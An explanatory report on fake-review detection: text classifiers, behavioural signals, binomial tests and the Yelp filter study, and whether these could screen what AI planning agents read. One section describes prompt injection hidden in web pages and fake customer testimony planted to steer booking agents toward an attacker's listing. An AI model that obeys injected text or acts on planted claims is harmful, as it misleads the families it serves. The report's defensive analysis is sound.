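# Detecting coordinated fake reviews, and whether the same methods can screen what an AI planning agent reads

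## Fake reviews and the agents that now read them

Opinion spam consists of reviews or comments written to mislead readers about a product, service or business. Academic research on detecting it began in 2007 and 2008 with Nitin Jindal and Bing Liu, computer scientists at the University of Illinois at Chicago. In *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, Jindal and Liu (2008) studied 5.8 million Amazon reviews. They wrote that a fake review can promote its target with undeserved praise or demote a rival with unjust criticism. They also counted as spam reviews that discuss only the brand, and advertisements or questions posted as reviews. People can recognise these by reading them, but Jindal and Liu read a large number of reviews and could not reliably pick out the fakes, because a careful spammer can write one that looks like any honest customer's.

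Reviews are one kind of user-generated content, which is text that ordinary users can post or edit, such as forum comments and wiki pages. The University of Illinois at Chicago's project page, *Opinion Spam Detection*, lists fake comments, fake blogs and fake social media posts as forms of the same practice as fake reviews. The harm a fake review does depends on what buyers already think of the product. Fake praise for a product that everybody already likes changes little, as Jindal and Liu point out, but a fake attack on a product that most buyers like can do real damage.

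### Who writes fake reviews

Most of the motive for faking reviews is that shoppers will probably buy a product with mostly good reviews and pass over one with mostly bad reviews. Jindal and Liu found that the share of readers' votes marking a review as helpful fell from 80% for a product's first review to 70% for its tenth, and concluded that the first few reviews can be very influential. A seller with a new listing therefore has an added reason to fake the early ones. In their survey *Fake review detection techniques, issues, and future research directions*, Duma, Niu and colleagues (2024) note that some businesses pay people to write fake reviews, and they describe telling fake reviews from genuine ones as still a hard problem.

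Campaigns take two basic forms, according to *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features* (2020): one person posts from several accounts, or a business hires several people. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) describes accounts that spammers create for the purpose, accounts that hackers steal from real users and sell, and real users who write untruthful reviews for money. Real users with real histories are harder to catch than the purpose-made accounts, which in Ferrara's view are generally easy to catch because they review intensely and buy nothing.

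### Review, reviewer, group

A detector can assess a single review, a single reviewer (one account and its history) or a spammer group, which is a set of accounts that post fake reviews for the same targets. *A Robust Opinion Spam Detection Method Against Malicious Attackers in Social Media* (2020) uses the same three categories to describe earlier work. What counts as evidence depends on which of these the detector assesses. Wording is a text signal, which is available even without information about the author. An account's timing, ratings and history are behavioural signals. Behaviour that shows up only when a detector compares several accounts is a coordination signal.

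*Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) includes an example that shows why it helps to examine reviewers in groups. Three Amazon accounts each gave five stars to the same three products within four days. None had reviewed anything else, and all were among the products' early reviewers. Yet each account looked genuine on its own. No review copied another or sounded deceptive, and five of the nine had perfect helpfulness scores from readers. The paper defines a group by accounts, so one person using three accounts also counts as a spammer group.

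Such groups are visible because their members are paid. A hired reviewer cannot earn much from one review, so each one reviews many products, and the same accounts repeatedly appear together on the same product pages.

### How a planning agent books a tour

A planning agent is an AI system that breaks a request into steps, searches and reads the web, revises its steps based on what it reads, and then recommends or acts. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an early commercial example, a ChatGPT feature that finds hundreds of online sources and combines them into a report. Agents have since come closer to making purchases. In July 2026, the travel news site Skift tested travel apps that run inside chatbots and can return prices and booking buttons, including one from the tour seller Viator. Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) found that ChatGPT often failed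 to use these apps even after the user had connected them. Dent's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) reported that Booking.com introduced an agent in September that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that research agents differ in design but are converging on the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating, and synthesizing. Suppose a family asks such an agent to book a half-day jeep tour for two adults and two children on Saturday.

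The agent first splits the request into smaller questions: which companies run half-day tours, which take children, what they charge, and what past customers thought. It turns each question into one or more searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard set-up in which the search tool returns only a title, an address and a short snippet for each result, and a separate fetch tool returns the content of a page the agent selects. So the agent picks a few results and reads them, perhaps two company websites, a review site and a forum thread.

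The agent then revises its searches. If a reviewer in the thread complains that one company's jeeps have no child seats, the agent may search for child seats at every company on its list, even though the family never asked about them. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that what the agent has already read determines its next queries. Whoever wrote an early page therefore has some control over where the research goes. After a few rounds, the agent compares the companies and chooses one. Along the way it has to decide which claims to believe, and Luo and colleagues note that most systems leave that to the model's implicit judgement of how authoritative, consistent and recent a source is.

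In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions to three open research agents and found that 17 to 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved led to user-generated content. Different questions on the same topic repeatedly returned the same few pages. To reach the family's agent, an attacker therefore only has to find the thread that most jeep-tour searches return, without guessing how the family will word its request.

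### Commands and testimony

Planted content is any text that someone puts on a public page to steer its readers, including AI agents. It can influence an agent in two different ways.

One way is prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions for an AI system that did not come from its user. A jeep company might hide an instruction in its web page for any AI assistant to ignore the other companies and recommend this one. The attack succeeds if the model follows text it was only supposed to read.

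Planted content can also take the form of customer testimony. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) built their attacks from ordinary-looking reviews. In each one, a supposed customer describes a visit, makes a claim about the companies, and recommends the attacker's listing as the better option. The claim might be a safety hazard at the established companies, such as a lapsed certification, an institution's endorsement of the attacker's listing, or just a comparison of service. None of these reviews addresses the model or tells it to do anything. When the agent reads about a hazard, it rules out the honest companies to protect the family and reaches the attacker's listing through its own reasoning. In their tests, these reviews steered agents about as often as injected commands did.

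Testimony in reviews is harder to defend against than commands. A tour agent has no reason to follow orders in a review, so a defender could in principle remove every command without losing anything useful. But the family wants the agent to take into account what reviewers report. An honest warning about a lapsed certification has the same form as an invented one, and an agent that ignored both would be less useful. Luo and colleagues argue more generally that prompt injection involves data being executed as instructions, whereas a research agent's job is to draw conclusions from data. They consider the problem closer to judging whether information is credible.

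### Four places for a filter

Someone could try to stop a fake review at four points between the person who writes it and the agent that books the tour.

The review platform has the best evidence for detecting fakes. Even an outsider can collect eight fields for every review from Amazon's public pages, as Jindal and Liu did, including the reviewer's identity, the product, the rating and the date. The platform also knows who bought the product, and Amazon marks reviews from buyers. A platform can delete a fake before any person or agent reads it. But the agent's developer does not control how well the platform does this, and Luo and colleagues do not include removal by the platform among their five layers of published defences for research agents.

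A search engine can demote pages and sites or leave them out of its index, and an agent's developer can get a similar effect by excluding whole classes of source. Neither method can target one fake comment without also affecting the honest ones in the same thread. Zhang and colleagues found that dropping all user-generated content blocked their attack but also made the agents' reports worse. Some agents, such as AI browsers, bypass the index by reading whatever page the user has open.

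The next place to screen each item is between retrieval and the model, before the agent reads it. Current products usually do this with an injection detector, a classifier that looks for commands in the text. Its input is generally little more than the text of one item.

The last stage is the agent's own reasoning. A developer can instruct the agent to seek corroboration from sources independent of one another before it acts on a serious claim. At this stage the agent can compare everything it has collected, unlike a screen that checks items one at a time. But its only information about the accounts behind the reviews is what the page displayed. Checking the finished answer against its citations adds little, because this can confirm that a source contains a claim but not that the claim is true.

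An agent therefore tends to have less evidence about authors than the platform does. The platform has an account's whole history, while an agent working from search snippets may have only a title, an address and a line or two of text.

### Measuring a filter

Research on review spam and research on agent security use different measures, and an invented example illustrates both. A site has 200 reviews of jeep tours in the family's destination, of which 20 are fake and 180 genuine. A filter gives every review a suspicion score and removes the 25 that score above a cut-off, of which 16 are fake and 9 genuine. The family's request then goes to the agent 50 times, and the agent picks the attacker's company in 15 of those runs.

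| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of fake reviews that the filter removes | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of genuine reviews that the filter wrongly removes | 9 of 180, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of removed reviews that were in fact fake | 16 of 25, or 64% |
| AUROC | Chance that a randomly chosen fake has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine review | 3,240 of 3,600 possible pairs, or 0.90 |
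| Attack success rate | Share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted | 15 of 50, or 30% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank reviews, regardless of the cut-off. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A high value does not guarantee that any particular cut-off will be acceptable in practice.

Precision depends heavily on how common fakes are. Suppose the site had 2,000 reviews, still with 20 fakes, and the filter kept the same recall and false-positive rate. The filter would remove 16 fakes and 99 genuine reviews, and its precision would fall from 64% to about 14%. Researchers who test a filter on a collection in which half the reviews are fake can therefore report much higher precision than it would achieve on a working site.

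Recall does not determine attack success either. Suppose an attacker plants 20 fake reviews and its company wins 30 of 50 runs. A filter that removes 16 of the fakes might only cut that to 15 wins, because the remaining four are often enough to sway the agent. An attack success rate also needs a baseline, since the agent might have picked that company anyway. In experiments by Zendel and colleagues, agents that saw no planted reviews chose the target on 0.7% of queries. Studies also define success differently. Zendel and colleagues count a run only if the agent names the attacker's listing as its main or only recommendation, while Zhang and colleagues record whether a report mentions the target at all. Luo and colleagues found more than ten incompatible success measures across 34 studies, so it is rarely safe to compare percentages from different papers directly.

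### Whether the old methods carry over

A planted review that poses as a customer's account is opinion spam by the original definition. In 2008, Jindal and Liu wrote of reviews that mislead readers "or opinion mining systems", and a planning agent is a much more capable system of that sort. Review platforms learned that they could not identify fake reviews from text alone, and detection moved towards timing, coordination between accounts, and the network of who reviews what. Zendel and colleagues observe that defences for agents have not made this shift. The question is whether methods built for review sites can also screen what an agent reads.

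These detection methods may not transfer completely. The filter may not have access to the signals they rely on. The attack may also be too small to leave a pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues concede that a group that works together only once is hard to catch by its collective behaviour, and an attacker may need only a handful of reviews on the right page to steer an agent. An account with no history does not stand out much either, since 68% of reviewers in Jindal and Liu's Amazon data had written exactly one review.

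## Classifying a review by its text

When a reviewer has posted only one review, a filter must rely mostly on its wording. A text classifier uses a review's text to score how likely it is to be fake. The method is fairly simple, but finding reviews known to be fake, which the classifier needs for training, is much harder.

### From labelled reviews to a score

A developer starts with a collection of reviews labelled fake or genuine, then converts each review into numbers called features. The simplest features count word n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, so "clean" is a 1-gram and "clean jeep" is a 2-gram. Others count parts of speech, such as pronouns and adjectives, or words from lists that psychologists have compiled for topics such as family, money and emotion. During training, an algorithm gives each feature a weight, positive if the feature suggests a fake review and negative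 if it suggests a genuine one, and adjusts the weights until they separate the two sets of labelled reviews as well as they can.

Suppose that training on jeep-tour reviews produces weights of +1.0 for each "amazing", +1.5 for "my husband" and −1.2 for "back seat", with a starting value of −2. A review with two uses of "amazing" and one of "my husband" gets a total of −2 + 2 + 1.5 = 1.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), converts a total s into a probability that the review is fake, which here is 0.82. If the reviewer had also mentioned the back seat, the total would be 0.3 and the probability 0.57. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.7, the filter removes the first version and keeps the second. A spammer who guesses the rule can therefore get the same review past the filter by adding "back seat".

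Newer classifiers use features learned by a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It converts a review into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista, 2026) used a transformer called RoBERTa, which represents each review with 768 numbers. After training, it was 81.3% accurate on hotel and restaurant reviews, compared with 80.7% for the most accurate model that used word counts. But it caught 69% of the fakes, while the word-count model caught only 46%.

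### Copied reviews as labels

Jindal and Liu could not label fake reviews by reading them, so they looked for copied ones. Someone who posts the same words about two different products is probably not describing either of them. Jindal and Liu compared reviews by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of 2-grams that two reviews share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They treated pairs that scored 90% or more as duplicates.

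The sentences "the guide was friendly and the jeep was clean" and "the guide was friendly and the boat was clean" have eight 2-grams each. They share six, and there are ten different ones in all, so the similarity is 60%. In longer texts, each changed word lowers the similarity less. If a spammer changes two scattered words in a 100-word review in which no 2-gram repeats, the similarity is still 92%, but a third change lowers it to 89% and the pair escapes detection.

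The search found 55,319 suspicious duplicates among the 5.8 million Amazon reviews. In 50,869 of them, one account used the same text for different products. The rest came from different accounts. Jindal and Liu left out repeats by one account on one product, because a customer can create these by clicking submit twice.

They then trained a classifier on reviews of manufactured goods such as electronics, treating 4,488 duplicates as fake and the other 218,514 reviews as genuine. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 with all their features, including ratings and facts about the reviewer, but only 0.63 with text features alone, which is not far above chance. Their text features were crude, mostly the share of positive and negative words, capitals, numerals and mentions of the brand. The same features did much better on advertisements and reviews that discussed only the brand, with an AUROC of 0.90,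 because the people who post those make little effort to hide.

A classifier that only finds duplicates is of little use, because comparing reviews directly finds them more easily. Jindal and Liu hoped that theirs would also detect fakes that nobody had copied. To check, they scored the remaining reviews and looked at reviewers who had rated several products of one brand, all well below the average. The highest-scoring tenth of reviews contained 44% of these reviewers' reviews, against the 10% expected by chance. This suggests that the classifier can detect such fakes, but a run of low ratings does not prove fraud, and the check used all the features, not just the text. Some of the 218,514 "genuine" reviews were presumably fake as well.

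### Fakes written to order

Another way to obtain labels is to pay people to write fakes. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) argued that duplicates are unlikely to represent deceptive reviews in general. They commissioned 400 fake reviews, 20 for each of the 20 most popular hotels in Chicago, from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers asked each worker to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, favourable review in the voice of a customer. Each worker could write only one review and was paid one dollar.

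The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor pages for the same hotels. Ott and colleagues kept only five-star reviews in English of at least 150 characters, and dropped those by first-time authors, who they thought were more likely to be spammers. They then drew 400 of the remaining 2,124 reviews, choosing ones similar in length to the fakes.

Three students then judged 160 of the 800 reviews, half of them fake. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the first did significantly better than chance. All three were too trusting, and one labelled fewer than 12% of the reviews as fake.

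The classifiers did far better. Ott and colleagues tested them only on reviews of hotels excluded from training. Counts of parts of speech gave 73.0% accuracy, 80 psychological word categories gave 76.8%, and single words gave 88.4%. Adding two-word sequences to the single words raised accuracy to 89.6%. Adding the psychological categories as well gave the best result, 89.8%, but that last improvement was not statistically significant.

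The classifier's weights suggest that genuine reviews used more concrete and spatial words, such as "bathroom", "floor" and "small". The fakes used more superlatives and said more about the trip and the people on it, with words such as "vacation" and "my husband". This makes sense if the writers had never been inside the hotel. The fakes also used "I" more often, although earlier psychological studies had found that liars use it less. Ott and colleagues speculate that their writers were trying to sound like real guests. "Chicago" and "Hilton" also counted as signs of a fake, but those words wouldn't help screen reviews of jeep tours.

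### The labelling problem

The "nearly 90%" figure was the benchmark for some years, but it is now best read as a result about one kind of fake in 2011. The fakes came from Mechanical Turk workers who were offered a dollar and did not know the hotel, unlike professionals who write reviews every day or owners who know their hotel in detail. All the reviews were favourable, and half were fake, a far higher share than on most sites. The genuine reviewers had all posted on TripAdvisor before, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise experienced TripAdvisor reviewers.

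A developer wants a collection of fake reviews that spammers actually posted, with labels known to be correct. Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues note in *Fake Opinion Detection* that most studies have no such collection to test against. Spammers rarely confess, and a review that looks genuine may be fake.

Some researchers take their labels from a review site's own filter. This gives them many real reviews, but a classifier trained on these labels learns to imitate the filter, including its mistakes. The filter may also rely on evidence outside the text. On Yelp, wording has been less useful than reviewers' behaviour for identifying filtered reviews.

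Kostin and colleagues trained their classifier on a mixture of commissioned hotel reviews and reviews from Yelp. Their full system treats a score below 0.3 or above 0.7 as final. For anything in between, it finds the 20 most similar reviews among 768,683 that carry labels from Yelp's filter. It then passes the three closest to a language model, along with the share of the 20 that are fake, and the model decides. This step raised precision and lowered recall, with no significant change in a measure that combines the two. The results for the full system depend heavily on what it had to judge:

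| Reviews in the test | Share fake | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants, same sources as in training | 30% | 82% | 74% | 63% |
| Hotels from a new collection | 10% | 77% | 20% | 45% |
| The same collection, after retraining on part of it | 10% | 86% | 35% | 33% |
| Amazon products, with machine-written fakes | 50% | 63% | 64% | 58% |
| The same products, after retraining on part of them | 50% | 84% | 81% | 88% |

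On the new hotel collection, four in five of the reviews the system flagged were genuine. Retraining lowered this to about two in three, but the system then missed two thirds of the fakes. Its accuracy was 86%, lower than the 90% a filter would have achieved by removing nothing. Retraining helped a great deal on the Amazon products, but it required labels for 60% of the target reviews. A developer facing a new kind of fake would not have those labels.

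### Reviews that a language model wrote

Machine-written reviews seem to solve the labelling problem, because researchers who generate the fakes know which ones they are. Kostin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a trained detector identified reviews by GPT-2 and an older model with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for people. The Amazon fakes in the table come from that study's dataset, so they are much cruder than what a spammer would use today. *MAiDE-up* (Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea, 2024) extended this work to ten languages, with 10,000 real hotel reviews and 10,000 written by a GPT model. It found that the language, the hotel's location and the review's sentiment all affect how well a detector works.

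In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tried harder to disguise generated reviews as human ones. They first studied how people write Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods. The reviews averaged 30 words, and more than half contained misspellings. They used these observations to write a long prompt for OpenAI's o1 model, in which they asked for varied lengths, a casual tone, selective slang, about five mistakes in every ten reviews, and memories that suggested real use of the product. They also asked for negative reviews that didn't exaggerate and three-star reviews that mixed praise with criticism.

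The test used 25 of these reviews and 25 genuine ones. The two sets did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, number of mistakes or any other feature the researchers compared, but with so few reviews, even sizeable differences might not be statistically significant. The fakes averaged 66 words and the genuine reviews averaged 36, for instance.

A sample of 288 British adults judged all 50 reviews, with the product information beside each one. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. They recognised 66% of the genuine reviews but only 36% of the fakes. Their confidence averaged 67 out of 100 and was not significantly related to their accuracy.

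Meng and colleagues then gave the same reviews to seven language models, three times each. Accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50.0%. The models detected just 9% of the fakes overall, because most of them classified nearly every review as genuine. Grok-3 classified all of them that way, and o1 detected almost none of the fakes it had written itself. People tended to distrust enthusiastic reviews with high ratings, while the models relied more on length, so the models did better on long genuine reviews and worse on long fakes.

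Fifty reviews from one product category and one generator are limited evidence for the paper's claim that machines cannot tell the difference. The models it used as judges are also out of date. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,000 texts by people and 15,000 by the models themselves. The models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 60.5% accuracy and wrongly flagged 36.5% of the human texts. The eight models from 2026 averaged 93.7% and wrongly flagged 3.6%. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about 99% accurate.

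This is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to reviews. The texts in this test were typically 150 to 300 words, several times the length of an ordinary Amazon review. The prompts specified a topic, a form and a length, without an elaborate disguise like the one Meng and colleagues devised. The human texts came from a public collection, which the newer models may have seen in training. Even the 2026 models missed 13.4% of the text written by models of their own generation. If they did equally well on a site with 1,000 reviews, 100 of them machine-written, they would catch about 87 of those and wrongly flag about 32 of the 900 written by people.

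### New models, new languages and small edits

A spammer can switch to a new language model on the day it comes out. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) points out that new models appear too quickly for anyone to collect training samples from them all. A useful detector therefore has to work on text from models that weren't in its training data.

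Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DetectRL-X*, tested 12 detectors of AI-generated text in eight languages, including on generators, subjects and languages left out of training. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall. The best were transformers trained on labelled examples, and the top one averaged 95.6% across all the tests. The others were mostly statistical detectors, which measure, for example, how predictable a text is to a language model. Perplexity tests, which researchers have tried on text planted for agents, measure the same thing. The statistical detectors need less training but did worse. Binoculars, one of the better known, scored 76% on ordinary text, 53% after paraphrasing and 46% after small changes to the characters, such as deletions or invisible spaces.

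Trained detectors lost more performance than statistical ones on languages outside the training data. A hotel may have reviews in a dozen languages, and a detector trained mainly on English may do much worse on the others. The collection covers news, novels, academic writing, encyclopedia entries and web text, but no reviews, so the 95.6% figure is probably optimistic for a two-line comment about a tour.

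Even a perfect detector would show a platform only how someone produced a review, not whether that person took the tour. An honest customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a complaint or write it in a second language, and a person can write a fake review without a chatbot. The detectors' best average score also fell to 87.7% when Wu and colleagues added a third category, for human text that a model had polished, expanded or condensed.

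Spammers probably use language models to write fake reviews. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, examined more than 13 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, around the dates when OpenAI released models or cut prices. They compared reviews that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed transaction or experience with reviews it had not. In the week after a release or price cut, the unverified reviews became more negative relative to the verified ones, with more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ratings. The effect was modest and mainly followed model releases. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were posting fake negative reviews of competitors, though they allow that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism. Their method does not identify individual reviews as machine-written, and they chose it partly because they found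 no conclusive evidence that this can be done reliably from wording alone.

### What the wording can still reveal

Text remains good evidence of copying. The Jaccard test fails after a few edits, but embeddings can match reviews with the same meaning but different wording. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that takes a suspicious review and retrieves the 25 most similar ones from the past 30 days. The similarity score weights meaning and exact wording equally, which helps with both reworded templates and unusual promotional terms. The system also compares the photographs and adds the accounts, devices and internet addresses behind the reviews. A language model then assesses all of this together.

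On a collection of 300,000 JD.com reviews, this system had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 90.1%. A text-based detector that Lu and colleagues trained on the same collection had a precision of 91.6% but a recall of only 64.8%. Part of the gain came from comparing reviews with one another, since removing similarity in meaning clearly lowered both precision and recall. Removing the accounts and devices reduced performance more than removing the similar reviews.

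A text filter is still worth running against careless campaigns. It can catch advertisements, reused templates and probably long, unedited chatbot answers. It takes little computing power and works on the first review from a new account. Removing a review for its style alone is much harder to justify, because the classifiers flagged so many genuine reviews on unfamiliar material. Someone who writes one short complaint, or has a current model write it with a few deliberate mistakes, will probably get past the filter.

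Comparing a review with others also requires a large collection to search. JD.com adds more than 1.5 million reviews to its database every day. A planning agent can run the same check on the few pages it has fetched, but it will find no match if those pages contain only one copy of a template.

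## Judging a reviewer by behaviour

Behavioural detectors score the dates and ratings of an account's reviews instead of the text. These are harder to disguise than the text, which a spammer can reword in seconds.

### Signals from a single account

Mukherjee, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Spotting Opinion Spammers using Behavioral Footprints*, turned the habits they expected of spammers into scores between 0 and 1, with high scores suggesting spam. They computed these for 985,765 Amazon reviews by 50,704 accounts that each had at least three reviews. Nobody knew which accounts belonged to spammers, so they used a statistical model that assumes two kinds of review, spam and non-spam. The procedure labels the reviews at random, then repeats two steps 3,000 times. It estimates how each kind behaves, and relabels each review according to how well it fits. The last two columns of the table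 show the resulting averages, which are the model's estimates rather than measurements of known spammers.

| Signal | Rule | Spam | Non-spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | The account's busiest day, divided by the busiest day of any account (21 reviews) | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Extreme ratings | Share of ratings that are one or five stars | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Rating deviation | Share of ratings more than about 2.5 stars from the average of the product's other reviews | 0.68 | 0.34 |
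| Self-similarity | Highest cosine similarity between any two of the account's reviews | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Early reviewing | Share of reviews for which 1 − m/7 exceeds 0.69, where m is months since the product's launch | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| First reviews | Share of reviews that were the product's first | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Burst | 1 − d/28, where d is the number of days between first and last review, or 0 if d is over 28 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

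Cosine similarity compares the word counts of two texts. It is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The early-reviewing rule covers roughly the first two months after launch. An account that posted all its reviews within a week has a burst score of 1 − 7/28 = 0.75, the average for the spam group.

Fazzolari, Buccafurri and colleagues (2020), in *Experience*, define some of these differently. They measure deviation as the average difference, in stars, between an account's ratings and the mean rating of each business it reviewed. An account that gives 5, 1 and 4 stars to businesses averaging 4, 4 and 3.5 deviates by (1 + 3 + 0.5)/3 = 1.5 stars. They measure account age as the number of days since the reviewer joined. They also cite a Yelp analysis in which 80% of spammers were active for at most two months, while 80% of other reviewers were active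 for at least ten months.

Honest customers do all of these things too. A family back from holiday may open an account, review the hotel, the jeep tour and four restaurants in one evening, and never log in again. That gives them a young account, a burst and a high daily count. Many people write only when they are delighted or furious, so they give only ones and fives. A faulty unit can put an honest rating far below the average, and some books and films divide opinion. Someone who buys the same shirt in three colours may paste one paragraph under all of them. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the share of first reviews hardly separates the two groups probably because enthusiasts buy products at launch.

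No single signal is therefore enough, so detectors combine them. To check their combined ranking, Mukherjee and colleagues asked three employees of the shopping sites Rediff and eBay India to examine 50 accounts each from its top, middle and bottom. On average, the judges considered 39 of the top 50 spammers, about five of the middle 50 and none of the bottom 50. Simply adding up the study's nine signals (the seven above and two for repeated reviews of one product) did nearly as well, with 32, 11 and none. Ranking accounts by readers' helpfulness votes put more suspected spammers at the trustworthy end than at the suspicious end. The judges' agreement with the model is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had received a list of well-known warning signs beforehand, some of them close to the signals being tested.

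### How improbable a record must be

Averages and shares ignore how many reviews an account has, so one odd rating out of one looks the same as 20 out of 20, even though it is much weaker evidence. Savage, Zhang and colleagues (2016) account for this in *Detection of opinion spam based on anomalous rating deviation* with a binomial test, which gives the chance that an honest reviewer would build up a given record by luck.

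A rating disagrees with the majority if it is below three stars when the product's mean is three or more, or the other way round. Let φ be the share of all ratings on the site that disagree. If an account has n ratings, of which k disagree, the chance of an honest account having at least that many is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) φ^i (1 − φ)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i ratings out of n.

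Suppose a site has two million accounts and φ is 10%. An honest account with 20 ratings would disagree with the majority about twice, and five disagreements would be enough to flag it at the usual 5% significance threshold. If all two million accounts were honest, that threshold could wrongly flag up to 100,000 of them. Savage and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of accounts (the Bonferroni correction), which here gives 0.05/2,000,000, or 1 in 40 million.

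| Disagreeing ratings out of 20 | Chance for an honest account | Flagged at 5% | Flagged at 1 in 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | No | No |
| 5 | 4.3% | Yes | No |
| 12 | 1 in 17 million | Yes | No |
| 13 | 1 in 255 million | Yes | Yes |

An account with two reviews can never reach this threshold. At worst, both reviews disagree with the majority, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. If a million honest accounts had two reviews each, about 10,000 would have that record. Seven disagreements out of seven, with a chance of 1 in 10 million, still fall short, so the smallest account the test can flag has eight reviews, all against the majority. Savage and colleagues excluded accounts with fewer than three reviews, which they thought required other methods.

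Successful spammers can also move the mean and make honest reviewers look like the odd ones out. Suppose three honest customers give a tour two stars and three fake accounts give it five. The mean is 3.5, and the honest customers disagree with it. Savage and colleagues correct for this by weighting each account's ratings by the share of its reviews that agree with the majority, then recalculating the means and repeating this up to ten times. If the honest accounts have a weight of 0.9 and the fake ones 0.4, the tour's mean falls to 2.9 and the fake accounts become the ones that disagree.

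Savage and colleagues ran the test on five million Amazon reviews. After they dropped flagged accounts with more than 50 reviews, 187 flagged accounts remained. These accounts repeated their own text and posted several reviews on one day significantly more often than a random sample of accounts. Their use of extreme ratings was mostly similar to the sample's, which is a reason to give that signal little weight. Savage and colleagues also inspected the 20 flagged accounts with the highest share of disagreeing ratings and found supporting evidence of spam for at least 17.

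Some of those 17 were probably sincere. One reviewer had repeatedly attacked albums by three female pop singers with a similar style, and another seemed to rate books by their politics. Savage and colleagues call this "agenda spam" and argue that it still pollutes the site, but these reviewers may not have been paid. The test assumes that all honest reviewers disagree with the majority at the same rate, so a tiny probability shows only that an account doesn't behave like a typical honest reviewer. The test also misses much paid praise. A hired reviewer who gives five stars to a tour averaging 4.2 agrees with the majority, so the test counts that rating in the account's favour.

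### The Yelp study

*What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known study of how much behaviour adds to text. Yelp runs every review through a secret filter and moves the suspicious ones to a separate list, which anyone can read. Mukherjee and colleagues collected the filtered and unfiltered reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area, and treated the filtered ones as fake and the rest as genuine. Yelp had filtered out 802 of 5,678 hotel reviews and 8,368 of 58,517 restaurant reviews, about 14% of each.

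They trained classifiers on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other four. The text features were much the same as those Ott and colleagues had used on commissioned hotel reviews. The five behavioural features were the reviewer's highest number of reviews in one day, share of positive ratings, average review length, rating deviation and self-similarity. Length and self-similarity also come from the text, although neither depends on what the reviews say.

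| Features | Accuracy, hotels | Accuracy, restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Single words and word pairs | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Behaviour only | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Behaviour, single words and word pairs | 84.8% | 86.1% |

Grammar and psychological word categories made little difference to the text results. Among the behavioural features, review length mattered most. Removing it lowered the combined classifier's accuracy by about five points for hotels and four for restaurants.

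Three quarters of the spammers, meaning anyone with a filtered review in the data, had posted at least six reviews in a day, while 90% of other reviewers had never posted more than three. These counts must include reviews of other businesses, since the sample averages fewer than two reviews per person. About 85% of spammers gave four or five stars in more than 80% of their reviews, and 80% of spammers deviated from the average rating by at least 2.5 stars. Together, these figures imply that most spammers were praising businesses that other customers disliked.

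All the accuracies come from tests in which half the reviews were filtered. At the same error rates, a behavioural classifier run on the full hotel collection would catch about 680 of the 802 filtered reviews, but it would also flag about 910 of the 4,876 others. More than half of its flags would be wrong, even by Yelp's own labels.

### Why commissioned fakes were easier

Mukherjee and colleagues first tested their own version of Ott and colleagues' word-based method on the original reviews, where it was 88.8% accurate, close to the published figure. They then copied the original conditions as closely as they could on Yelp, using only four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels, and accuracy was at most 67.6%. When they trained on the commissioned fakes and tested on Yelp's filtered reviews, accuracy fell to between 53% and 55%, hardly better than guessing.

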